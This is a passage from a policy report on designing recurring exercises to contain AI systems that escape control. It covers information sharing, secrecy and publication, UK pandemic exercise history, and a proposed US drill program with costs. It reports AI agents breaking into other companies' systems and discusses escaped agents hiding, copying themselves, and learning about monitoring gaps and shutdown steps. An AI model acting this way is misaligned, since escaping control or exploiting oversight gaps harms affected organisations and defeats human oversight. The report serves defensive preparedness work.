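**Antitrust protection.** Competing developers that agree to delay a model or cut off a customer might be accused of collusion, even if they did it for safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It would probably cover a warning about a password stolen by an escaped agent, but probably not a developer's admission that it takes nine hours to approve a shutdown. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, thinks the law's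 definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to update them. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The law's future is uncertain. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods in spending bills, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current extension lasts until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want one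 through 2035. Daniel has seen little change in how much companies share, but says the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. It could also worry developers holding their first joint exercise.

A federal agency that gets collective advice from outsiders normally has to announce the meetings and keep public records. DHS exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) from these rules, and companies and officials met privately through it from 2006 until DHS ended it in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that representatives of several industries said they had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government as a result.

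In July 2026 DHS created a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, initially for two years. It also holds closed meetings but has to post their agendas, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*. It allows councils that cover several industries. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee suggests that one such council could cover AI threats.

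Industry groups complain that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections they had under CIPAC. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes these protections as the feature companies valued most. But the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) has no clause on liability or antitrust. Companies may have been thinking of other laws that covered what they said in the meetings, or of a later version of the charter. The 2022 charter makes CIPAC's records subject to freedom-of-information law, so records of closed meetings might still be made public.

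The exemption matters more after an exercise than during it. A developer that calls a cloud provider about a simulated escape isn't advising the government. But if companies and officials later meet to agree on recommendations, that probably does count as advice, and they would need a council like ANCHOR-CI to meet in private.

### What would an exercise need to know?

Much of what responders need is not very secret. For example, OpenAI has already published how quickly it can halt a job, but would have good reason not to publish how the system works. The table shows one way to sort the information by sensitivity.

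| Information | Sensitivity | Danger if it leaks | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a shutdown, and how long it takes | Low | An impostor might try to give the order | Developer, cloud providers and government responders |
| Where models run | Moderate for one site, high for a full list | Attackers could pick targets, and competitors could estimate computing capacity | Each cloud provider for its own sites; one government office for a sealed full list |
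| Models used only inside the company | High | Competitors would learn what is coming | Developer and a few officials with security clearances |
| Technical steps in a shutdown | High | An intruder or an AI system could learn to block them | Developer, and an evaluator who reads them on site |
| Gaps in monitoring | Very high | An intruder or an AI system would know where nobody is looking | Developer, and an evaluator who reads about them on site |

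Other players can often work with a less sensitive version of a firm's information. A cloud provider searching for copies of an unreleased model needs to know what the model can do and what traces it leaves, but not its name or when the developer plans to sell it. A government official needs to know that a developer can't see what some of its agents are doing, but not which agents.

Developers also have to keep some of this information from their own AI systems. Unlike a utility's equipment, a developer's AI agents might be able to read an exercise report if it is on a network they use, and could then learn which of their actions nobody checks. The developer should keep these files on machines its agents can't reach and out of the training data for new models.

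### Why might a developer still refuse?

Lawsuits are probably the most obvious reason for firms to withhold information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and fifteen states demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of endangering state and private computer systems and stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state also calls the company a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

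The Los Angeles Times reports that California considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If an OpenAI exercise in the spring had shown that its agents could escape from a test unnoticed, the after-action report would have been excellent evidence for the state. Florida had already made a similar argument in June, when it accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to look for problems it can't fix quickly.

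That advice is also risky, because a developer that never tested its shutdown procedure could look careless in court. One that found a fault and fixed it would have a better defense. A developer would be in the worst position if it found a serious fault and left it alone, as Greater Manchester Police did before the arena bombing.

Developers may also worry about what the government would do with the information. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation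 Upheld* (2026). (A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.)

The dispute did not involve an exercise, but in a loss-of-control exercise, developers would be asked to show how thoroughly they can control their models after release. One part of the government might find a developer's ability to shut down a model remotely reassuring, while another might see it as a reason not to buy the model. A developer would want a written promise that the findings would stay with the agency running the exercise and not affect the developer's contracts. The 2022 CIPAC charter contained no limits this narrow and let the federal government use what companies shared to further the council's objectives.

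Developers also worry about revealing information to competitors, which would make a joint exercise through the Frontier Model Forum difficult. Details of an unreleased model would be especially useful to a competitor.

### The case against secrecy

Critics can fairly object that these protections would let companies and governments hide failures from the people they endanger. TOPOFF's record supports this objection. DHS restricted the after-action reports, so few outsiders could press anyone to fix the recurring confusion over the color-coded alert system, although secrecy didn't cause that confusion.

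The public also has more at stake in an AI exercise than in most companies' internal tests. A hospital that relies on a single cloud region would want to know that the provider might shut that region down to contain an escaped system, and that nobody had worked out how to warn customers.

Most of the secrets in the table are technical details, however, and the public can hold a company to account without them. A program could announce that a named developer had a serious gap in its monitoring, give the deadline for closing it, and later report whether the developer met it. There are so few developers that leaving out the name would give the company little protection anyway. Security researchers often do something similar when they give a manufacturer time to fix a software flaw before publishing the details.

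If Congress shielded exercise findings from lawsuits, it could end that protection for any serious fault a company hadn't fixed by the same deadline. Companies would then face less legal risk if they looked for faults than if they didn't, but they couldn't use an exercise to escape liability for serious faults they knew about and left unfixed. Some faults would take longer to fix, so an independent body would need the power to grant extensions.

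### Evaluators, closed cells and fictional companies

An exercise can also limit who sees a developer's secrets by sending in a trusted evaluator, much as nuclear inspectors go into a plant. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, watches staff search for a simulated escaped agent in the developer's real monitoring system, and takes away only the times and ratings. This is the only one of the three methods that gives outsiders good evidence about a developer's real defenses, but it depends heavily on one person's skill and independence. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may rate it too generously, and one who later joins a competitor will still know the developer's secrets.

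A second method puts each company in a closed cell, a group whose discussions only its own staff and the controllers can see. The developer uses its real procedures in one room, and the cloud provider does the same in another. Controllers pass on only the messages that the companies would exchange in a real emergency. This method works well for testing whether the provider suspends the right accounts when the developer calls, but it can miss conflicts between plans. For example, two developers might both expect the same small team at the provider to help them first, and neither would find out unless a controller had seen both plans.

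The third method is to write a sanitized scenario with an invented company and model. Players can discuss it openly, invite competitors and publish nearly everything, as researchers did with the fictional FlowGPT in Europe. They can also discover that they disagree about who should call whom. But because the company is fictional, they can't test a real shutdown system or find out that the person they would call has left the company.

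Sanitized scenarios are therefore a sensible start for companies that don't yet trust each other. Once they have agreed on contacts and procedures, closed cells can test whether a real call gets through. Evaluators should examine shutdown systems and monitoring gaps, because a company's own account of these is hardest to check and a leak would do the most harm. A developer could still make its results look better by showing the evaluator only its best-monitored systems, so the evaluator should choose which ones to test.

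## What did the United Kingdom change after COVID-19?

The United Kingdom now promises to publish the findings of its largest exercises. It made this promise after an official inquiry showed that the government had learned of serious weaknesses more than three years before COVID-19 and fixed only some of them. Companies can often justify keeping exercise findings private, but governments have a weaker case for keeping their own failures secret.

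### How Britain exercised before 2020

In Britain, the department responsible for a subject in normal times also leads emergency planning for it, so the health department plans for pandemics. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates this work and runs COBR, the center where ministers manage a crisis. The Cabinet Office also keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Departments and local planners use the assessment to decide what to prepare for.

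Top-tier exercises involve COBR, but the Cabinet Office does not necessarily run them. For example, Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus, a top-tier simulation of an influenza pandemic in October 2016, for the Department of Health, according to the agency's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have their own governments and health services, took part in Cygnus and also held their own exercises.

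Cygnus and most of the planning around it concerned influenza. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official COVID-19 inquiry, its chair Baroness Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners expected other new diseases to infect a few hundred people at most, so no exercise in any of the four nations had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The official view of the risk had limited what people rehearsed, much as the fifteen National Planning Scenarios did in the United States.

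### What happened to the lessons of Cygnus?

More than 950 people took part in Cygnus over three days. Its report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that British plans were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

| Date | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee of ministers orders more work but does not discuss the report's main conclusion. It never meets again |
| March 2017 | The Cabinet Office and the Department of Health set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
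| April 2017 | The board's work plan omits three of the committee's requests, including studying whether nonessential workers should stay at home |
| August 2017 | The head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning staff warns that the program lacks resources |
| April 2018 | Ministers extend the deadline by a year, to early 2019 |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons remain incomplete |

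The follow-up had a list of lessons, a work plan and a board. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had found it reassuring that there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". But the board had chairs from two departments and reported to a committee that had stopped meeting, so no group of ministers was regularly asking which work was late.

Some of the delay came from planning for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, which took staff from pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that this planning also made the government "match fit" for COVID-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to the new emergency. He may be right, but the Cygnus work had missed its first deadline before no-deal planning peaked.

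It was also unclear how responsibility was divided between governments. The Welsh board appears to have waited for the UK board to update the 2011 national influenza strategy, but it never did. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the government replaced that strategy in March 2026, more than nine years after Cygnus.

Completing all 22 lessons would not have prepared Britain for everything that COVID-19 required. The Cygnus scenario started in the seventh week of a pandemic, so players had no chance to practice stopping the disease early. Hallett's claim that the country would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on past exercises is easier to support for social care. Cygnus had shown that care homes would need help if hospitals moved patients into them to free up beds, and the government had not solved this problem when COVID-19 began.

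### The inquiry's criticism

The same problems kept coming up in exercises between 2003 and 2016, including weak contact tracing and too little spare hospital capacity. Hallett concluded that exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves". Officials produced long documents and used jargon to disguise unfinished work. Staff changed jobs often, and their successors had no simple way to find the lessons from earlier exercises.

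Many of the people who would have to carry out the plans never saw the findings. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organization went to court. Nurses' representatives and private care home providers could not learn from it either.

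The association learned even later about Exercise Alice, which had simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in February 2016. It first heard of the exercise in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Alice produced 12 actions, including a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. The association's chief executive said that knowing quarantine might be important "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

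### What did the government accept?

The UK Government (2025) said in January 2025 that it broadly agreed with the inquiry, but on several points it promised less than Hallett had asked for.

| Subject | Inquiry's recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic exercise | Hold one across the UK at least every three years | Hold one in 2025 and test regularly afterwards, with no fixed interval |
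| Findings | Publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months | Publish findings from top-tier exercises only, which may take up to 12 months |
| Action plan | Publish within six months, naming who will take each step | Recommend agreeing on a plan within six months, with no clear promise to publish it |
| Archive | Keep all reports and plans in one online archive | Agree that one is needed and test possible systems |
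| Leadership | End the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country | Keep it, but give the Cabinet Office a larger role |

Both versions let the government withhold findings for national security reasons. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that ministers also avoided committing to a new independent body for emergency preparedness, which Hallett had called her most important recommendation.

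Limiting publication to the top tier avoids publishing a report on every small departmental exercise, which could take a lot of staff time. But Alice was a fairly small health exercise that did not rehearse a government-wide crisis, so the new rule would probably not have covered it, and councils might still never hear of a similar exercise.

The lack of a promise to publish action plans could matter even more. A reader could have learned from the Cygnus report in 2017 that Britain was unprepared, but would have needed a published action plan to see in 2018 that the work was late.

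The government kept lead departments, arguing that the body responsible for a subject has the best knowledge and relationships to manage its risks. However, this means the health department both leads a pandemic exercise and reports on it, which gives it the same incentive to be lenient as any host that grades itself. Hallett wanted a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the planning of exercises, which would help counter that incentive.

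### A program with yearly exercises

In its December 2022 resilience framework, the British government proposed reviving the National Exercising Programme, which had lapsed before the pandemic. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the House of Lords welcomed the idea, which two former defense secretaries had pressed for. The government's response to the inquiry scheduled one top-tier exercise a year from 2024 to 2028. It also announced a training academy with a hub to help organizations run exercises and manage the lessons from them. A wider review of national resilience led to the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025.

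The yearly schedule is more demanding than the American requirement of one national exercise every two years. But government policy, not a statute, requires it, and the program has already lapsed once. The schedule also leaves only two exercises in each three-year period for wars, blackouts, cyberattacks and everything else if every third exercise is about a pandemic, as Hallett wanted.

The devolved governments can cover some of these subjects themselves. The Scottish Government has held eight workshops since 2022 on emergencies including fuel shortages, severe space weather and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. These workshops are discussions among officials, so they can clarify who does what but can't test whether a system works.

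The House of Lords National Resilience Committee still thinks the country is unprepared. Its report *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, called the government complacent and said that most plans address one emergency at a time instead of several at once. It counted dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected. Hallett had described the pre-2020 system as labyrinthine and asked the government to simplify it.

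### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Seventeen local resilience forums took part in a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. They complained of inconsistent guidance and limited resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, and planners used their comments to help design the Pegasus scenario.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes a new enterovirus that spreads from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Players had one main exercise day for each phase:

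| Date | Phase |
|---|---|
| September 18, 2025 | Emergence: the disease appears |
| October 9, 2025 | Containment: authorities try to stop it from spreading |
| October 30, 2025 | Mitigation: it is spreading widely and they try to limit the harm |
| Planned for 2026 | Recovery |

Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses and academics. Baroness Anderson, a government minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that about 6,000 professionals worked on each of the first three phases. The organizers also consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups.

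Pegasus corrected two faults of Cygnus. It used a virus that was neither influenza nor a coronavirus, and it started early enough for players to try to contain the outbreak. But it also gave players weeks to rest between phases. According to Westminster Brief, one peer pointed out that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting. Anderson replied that the exercise was partly meant to make sure people knew each other and had the right procedures, which had been a problem during COVID-19. This is a reasonable aim, but the exercise can't have shown how well a team makes decisions after two months without a break.

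Another peer, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, said local forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. If those staff leave, their replacements may have to learn the same things in the next exercise.

### Were the deadlines met?

In November 2025 a member of Parliament asked when the findings would appear. Health minister Ashley Dalton answered that one report would cover all four phases and arrive "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025).

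Counted from the end of live participation on November 5, 2025, the inquiry's deadlines were early February 2026 for the report and early May for the action plan. But in March 2026 the government was still promising the full report for winter 2026, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). The government had missed the inquiry's report deadline and was on course to miss its own 12-month limit.

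The government could reply that Pegasus did not end in November, because the recovery phase was still to come. If that phase took place in summer 2026 as planned, a winter report would be well within 12 months of it and perhaps only slightly later than Hallett wanted. As with the late warning in the chlorine exercise, the result depends on the starting point used to measure the time. But counting only from the end of the last phase lets a government postpone its deadline by adding another phase, and hospitals have to wait a year to read about mistakes made on the first day.

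An interim report would have avoided most of this problem. Officials had early findings within five months, since they used them in the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy published on March 25, 2026. That is much faster than the follow-up to Cygnus, and it suggests the lessons are influencing policy. But outsiders can't tell which findings the strategy left out without seeing the findings themselves.

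The government has become more open about its response to the inquiry. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks the inquiry's recommendations. A similar dashboard for the lessons of each national exercise would let people see which corrections were overdue, information that FEMA does not disclose.

### Should governments publish what they find?

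In January 2026 Anderson said that the government had guaranteed a top-tier exercise every year and would publish the findings. The United States makes no such promise about its National Level Exercises, and its pandemic exercises have also been private. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a severe influenza pandemic. The draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* warned that the federal government lacked sufficient funding sources to respond to such a pandemic. Every state had an interest in knowing this, but the draft was labeled "do not distribute". A copy later appeared on a local news site.

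Privacy evidently did not make British officials candid, though the usual argument for secrecy is that it will. Hallett found plenty of euphemism in documents that officials had written for each other. The Cygnus report gives the argument some support, because its verdict on British plans was blunt and ministers might have softened it for publication. But the ministers who met to discuss Cygnus ignored that verdict.

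A minister who expects publication to bring bad headlines may ask for an easier scenario, or let reviewers spend months removing anything embarrassing. A fixed publication deadline limits the time for such edits but doesn't stop the minister from asking for an easier scenario, which is another reason to let outsiders challenge the scenario before the exercise.

Publishing findings also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Greater Manchester Police knew about the overloaded duty officer before the arena bombing, and British ministers knew about Cygnus. Publication helps mainly by informing people who can prepare on their own or press the government to act, such as councils, nurses and care homes. For Cygnus and Alice, these benefits would probably have outweighed the embarrassment.

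Security is a weaker objection to publishing findings from pandemic exercises than from exercises for other emergencies, because a virus can't change in response to a report. Findings from a cyber or loss-of-control exercise would need more protection, but the government could still publish the action plan with the technical details removed.

### Where would AI loss of control fit?

Britain's new arrangements could accommodate an exercise on AI loss of control. The Cabinet Office has been writing plans for individual catastrophic risks that specify when a risk has become catastrophic, who makes decisions, and how to activate the government's crisis response. A similar plan for AI would settle in advance a question that officials in the FlowGPT exercises had to debate during the simulated crisis.

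The lead-department model would fit AI loss of control less well. The department that oversees the AI Security Institute is the obvious leader because it has the most expertise. But given the "unsanctioned incident" in the institute's own testing, the department could plausibly end up managing an emergency it had helped to cause. The Cabinet Office would be a more independent organizer, with the institute as its technical adviser.

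An AI scenario would also have to compete for one of the yearly exercises. The House of Lords committee quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons. But exercises on those dangers would mostly involve human attackers. Planners could include loss of control without using up another year by adding it to a cyber exercise already scheduled. Halfway through, players would learn that the attacker was an AI system acting on its own, and would have to work out which parts of their plan still made sense.

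## What would a recurring AI loss-of-control program need?

Adding a runaway AI system to one cyber exercise would let officials practice only once. A recurring program would need a legal mandate, a lead office with authority over other agencies, money for participants, access to developers and cloud providers, evaluators who understand the technology, power to enforce corrections, and a rule about what to publish. Every earlier program lacked at least one of these. The design below is for the United States, where many of the leading developers and cloud providers are based.

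### Who orders it, and who runs it?

Congress could add a yearly AI exercise to the 2006 law that requires FEMA's national exercises. A statute would last longest, but AI executives think regulation has no chance of passing for now, according to Curi. The president could order exercises within weeks, though a successor could cancel them just as quickly. California could add drills to its AI law, but a state can't make federal agencies take part.

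The best course is probably to start with a presidential order and add a clause to a later law. That law could be the proposed requirement for a kill switch on advanced AI, which Curi says has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system, but a yearly test of the switch would show how much it could do.

An order would also make the White House's existing contacts with AI companies regular. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked its AI strategy as ad hoc.

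FEMA has the exercise method and a permanent program, but after TOPOFF 4 it couldn't make other departments correct their faults. CISA worked with AI companies in its 2024 tabletops but has no more authority over other departments than FEMA does. The National Security Council's staff has the president's backing but is too small to run drills every quarter. CISA could therefore run the exercises using FEMA's method, while one named White House official set priorities and settled disputes. That official would also need to set deadlines for agencies, which still had not proposed any solutions four months after the 2011 earthquake exercise.

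### Money and access

If participants pay their own costs, as federal agencies did in TOPOFF 3, the program looks cheap, but agencies may commit less to it. Grants can bring in states and hospitals, but they need to be new money. Connecticut paid for TOPOFF 3 out of funds meant for its own exercises. A fee on frontier developers, like the fees that support GridEx, would charge the companies that create the risk, but it would require a law and give developers a reason to lobby for cheaper exercises. A reasonable compromise is for companies to pay for their own staff and the federal government to pay for everyone else.

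Voluntary access to developers can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators examine confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when an exercise is likely to embarrass it. Congress could pass a law requiring developers to provide access.

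Federal contracts are a possible middle course. Tucker reports that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, so the government evidently has some leverage. A contract could require a developer or cloud provider to answer emergency calls and join one exercise a year. The requirement would not cover companies without federal contracts.

### Evaluators, corrections and publication

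An AI program could manage with about 20 good evaluators, whereas TOPOFF 4 had 650. Government employees would be the most independent from AI companies, but those with the right skills are expensive to hire. Specialists from organizations like METR have the skills but depend on developers for access. Engineers from competing developers may know the most, but they would see a rival's weaknesses. The program could pair a government evaluator with an independent specialist and have them rate each performance separately, although this would cost more.

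Someone must make participants fix what the evaluators find. Publishing a list of overdue corrections is easy, but it only works on organizations that care about the publicity. Canceling a contract is a stronger penalty, but officials may hesitate to use it against a supplier they need. Fines are easier to adjust, and California can already seek them when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. Inspectors general could report federal agencies' missed deadlines to Congress. A correction should count as complete only after staff pass an unannounced repeat of the task they failed.

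METR's work at Anthropic is a useful precedent for publication. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

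Full publication would discourage companies from taking part, but the public would learn nothing if everything were classified. The program could apply METR's rule to technical evidence and bar companies from redacting a few facts: the objective, the time taken, the rating, and the deadline for each correction. Competitors would gain very little from learning, for example, that a halt took 14 minutes.

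### A three-year calendar

Suppose the program includes five developers and three cloud providers. Evaluators use harmless test jobs and plant stand-ins for escaped agents, so no one has to run a dangerous system.

| When | Exercise | Participants | Objective | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third quarters, every year | Halt-order drill, unannounced | Night or weekend staff at each developer | Stop a test job within 10 minutes of the first alarm | $200,000 per round |
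| Second and fourth quarters, every year | Emergency-call drill, unannounced | Each developer's duty manager and a federal operations center | Within 15 minutes, reach an official who can act and has verified the caller | $200,000 per round |
| Year 1, fall | Functional exercise on searching | One developer, three cloud providers, CISA and the FBI | Suspend 95 percent of accounts with planted stand-ins within 6 hours | $3.2 million |
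| Year 2, fall | Functional exercise on a cloud shutdown | One cloud provider, a state, its hospitals and emergency call centers | Warn every affected hospital and call center 30 minutes before the shutdown | $3.2 million |
| Year 3, spring | Functional exercise across borders | Two developers, three cloud providers, and the US, British and Canadian governments | Get each foreign government's decision on suspending accounts within 4 hours | $3.2 million |
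| Year 3, fall | Full-scale exercise | All of the above | Stop every stand-in and correctly declare the search complete within 48 hours | $22 million |

OpenAI can already stop a job's output 35 seconds after an order, so most of the 10 minutes in the halt drill is time for people to make the decision. The cloud shutdown exercise would also help leaders estimate the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorize one if they know the harm will be manageable.

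Planners should announce the dates of the larger exercises well in advance. Some TOPOFF 3 participants did not settle their roles until a few months before the exercise, which strained the planning.

The prices are based on TOPOFF 3, plus 70 percent for inflation since 2005. Its full-scale exercise cost $13.1 million, or about $22 million today. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, a command post exercise for federal agencies cost $1.1 million and a cyber exercise cost $0.7 million. Together they would cost about $3.2 million now, which is a reasonable guess for a functional exercise that involves both officials and technical staff. The drill price of $40,000 per developer, which covers evaluators and preparation, is a looser guess.

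| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 12 rounds of drills | $2.4 million |
| Three functional exercises | $9.6 million |
| One full-scale exercise | $22 million |
| 25 permanent staff at $250,000 a year each | $18.8 million |
| Grants to states, hospitals and call centers | $6.5 million |
| Total | $59.3 million |

The grants match what Connecticut and New Jersey spent on TOPOFF 3 at today's prices, including recorded staff time. The total comes to about $20 million a year, excluding costs to the companies and other federal agencies. The full-scale exercise would probably involve fewer people than TOPOFF 3, but realistic copies of the developers' monitoring systems could use up the savings.

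### How quickly would the scenarios go out of date?

AI models are changing much faster than earthquakes or nuclear plants. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. The two years between FEMA's National Level Exercises are long enough for nearly seven doublings:

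24 months ÷ 3.6 months = 6.7 doublings

2^6.7 ≈ 100

Horizons would therefore grow about a hundredfold between one exercise and the next. The best public models now have horizons of about 27 hours, and a hundred times that is more than a year of full-time work.

Slow reports would cause the same problem as infrequent exercises. DHS still hadn't released the TOPOFF 4 report after 17 months. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow about 26-fold in that time.

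The difficulty of containing a system doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon. In January, METR (2026) published a researcher's account of the measure's limits. A time horizon estimates how much human work a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate, not how long the model can operate on its own. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Estimates for individual models are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to more than 20. A model's ability to hide or copy itself could improve faster or slower than its time horizon.

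The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Even so, with an error of up to 10 percent in the 3.6-month doubling time, two-year growth could range from 67-fold to 170-fold. In an earlier update, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

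The table compares the current rate with two slower rates that METR (2026) estimated in January, one for the period since 2023 and one for the whole period it has studied.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 131 days | 1.6-fold | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| 196 days | 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 13-fold |

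Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that all such trends exaggerate what models can do in real work. He compares horizons at an 80 percent success rate and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also thinks the gap is growing. But progress could speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

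Planners would be unwise to count on Naam's view of real work, though it may well be right. A two-year-old scenario would be badly out of date even at METR's slowest rate. Quarterly drills would help because models change much less in three months. The objectives can stay the same for years, since the time from alarm to halt means the same thing whatever the model can do. Planners may have to shorten the 10-minute limit as models become faster, but they can still compare the times.

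The three-year calendar is long enough for ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth. Planners should therefore set the dates and objectives at the start but write each scenario only about three months ahead. They should also give participants a short list of faults within 30 days of each exercise, even if the full report takes longer.

### Where the existing models fall short

An escaped AI system isn't tied to one city, so a developer, rather than a city, could host each search exercise. DHS chose the hosts of TOPOFF 4 early so that their officials could watch TOPOFF 3 and learn from it. The developer hosting next year's exercise could likewise watch this year's, but only from the government's operations center, so that it doesn't see a competitor's secrets.

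Private companies also own most of the tools for stopping an AI system. Gruetzemacher points out that they could install automatic circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while harsher measures against a hostile system would need national security authorization. Companies can practice using the circuit breakers in quarterly drills, and officials can practice authorizing the harsher measures in functional exercises. But nobody can shut down a cloud region for practice while customers are using it, so the most disruptive step would remain untested.

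Responders may rely on AI. Gruetzemacher lists deploying a "countermeasure AI" among the mildest responses to a hostile system. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can counter the harm people could do with freely downloadable models. These plans could fail if the responders' AI were a copy of the escaped model or had the same flaw. Halfway through a functional exercise, controllers could take away the developer's own models and measure how much this slowed its staff. The developer might then arrange to use a competitor's model in an emergency, although that model would have to read very sensitive logs.

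Exercise documents could also teach future models how responders search for them. The program can keep the full scripts on isolated machines, but its published results could end up in the public text that developers use to train models. The program should leave search methods out of its public reports, stop using a scenario once its details are public, and mark documents so that developers can filter them out of training data. Some developers will ignore the marks, so planners should assume that an AI system could know anything the program has published.

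Concealment is harder to rehearse. TOPOFF's Universal Adversary left clues for analysts to find, but a real AI system might leave none or plant false ones. A small team of specialists could play the system live and move the stand-ins when searchers got close. This would be better than a fixed script, though the team could only use tricks that people had thought of. Some drills should have no escape, because staff need practice at recognizing a false alarm. In the full-scale exercise, the players also have to decide for themselves when the search is over.

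### Several countries at once

Gruetzemacher notes that if a system spreads across borders, governments will have to cooperate or violate each other's sovereignty to contain it. Somani and colleagues urge developers, AI safety institutes and government departments to improve international coordination. The linked British and Canadian exercises in TOPOFF 3 are a good model for such coordination among allies. Its planners took great care to keep invented intelligence separate from real reports. An AI program would need to be at least as careful, because a government that mistook an exercise message for news of a real attack might retaliate.

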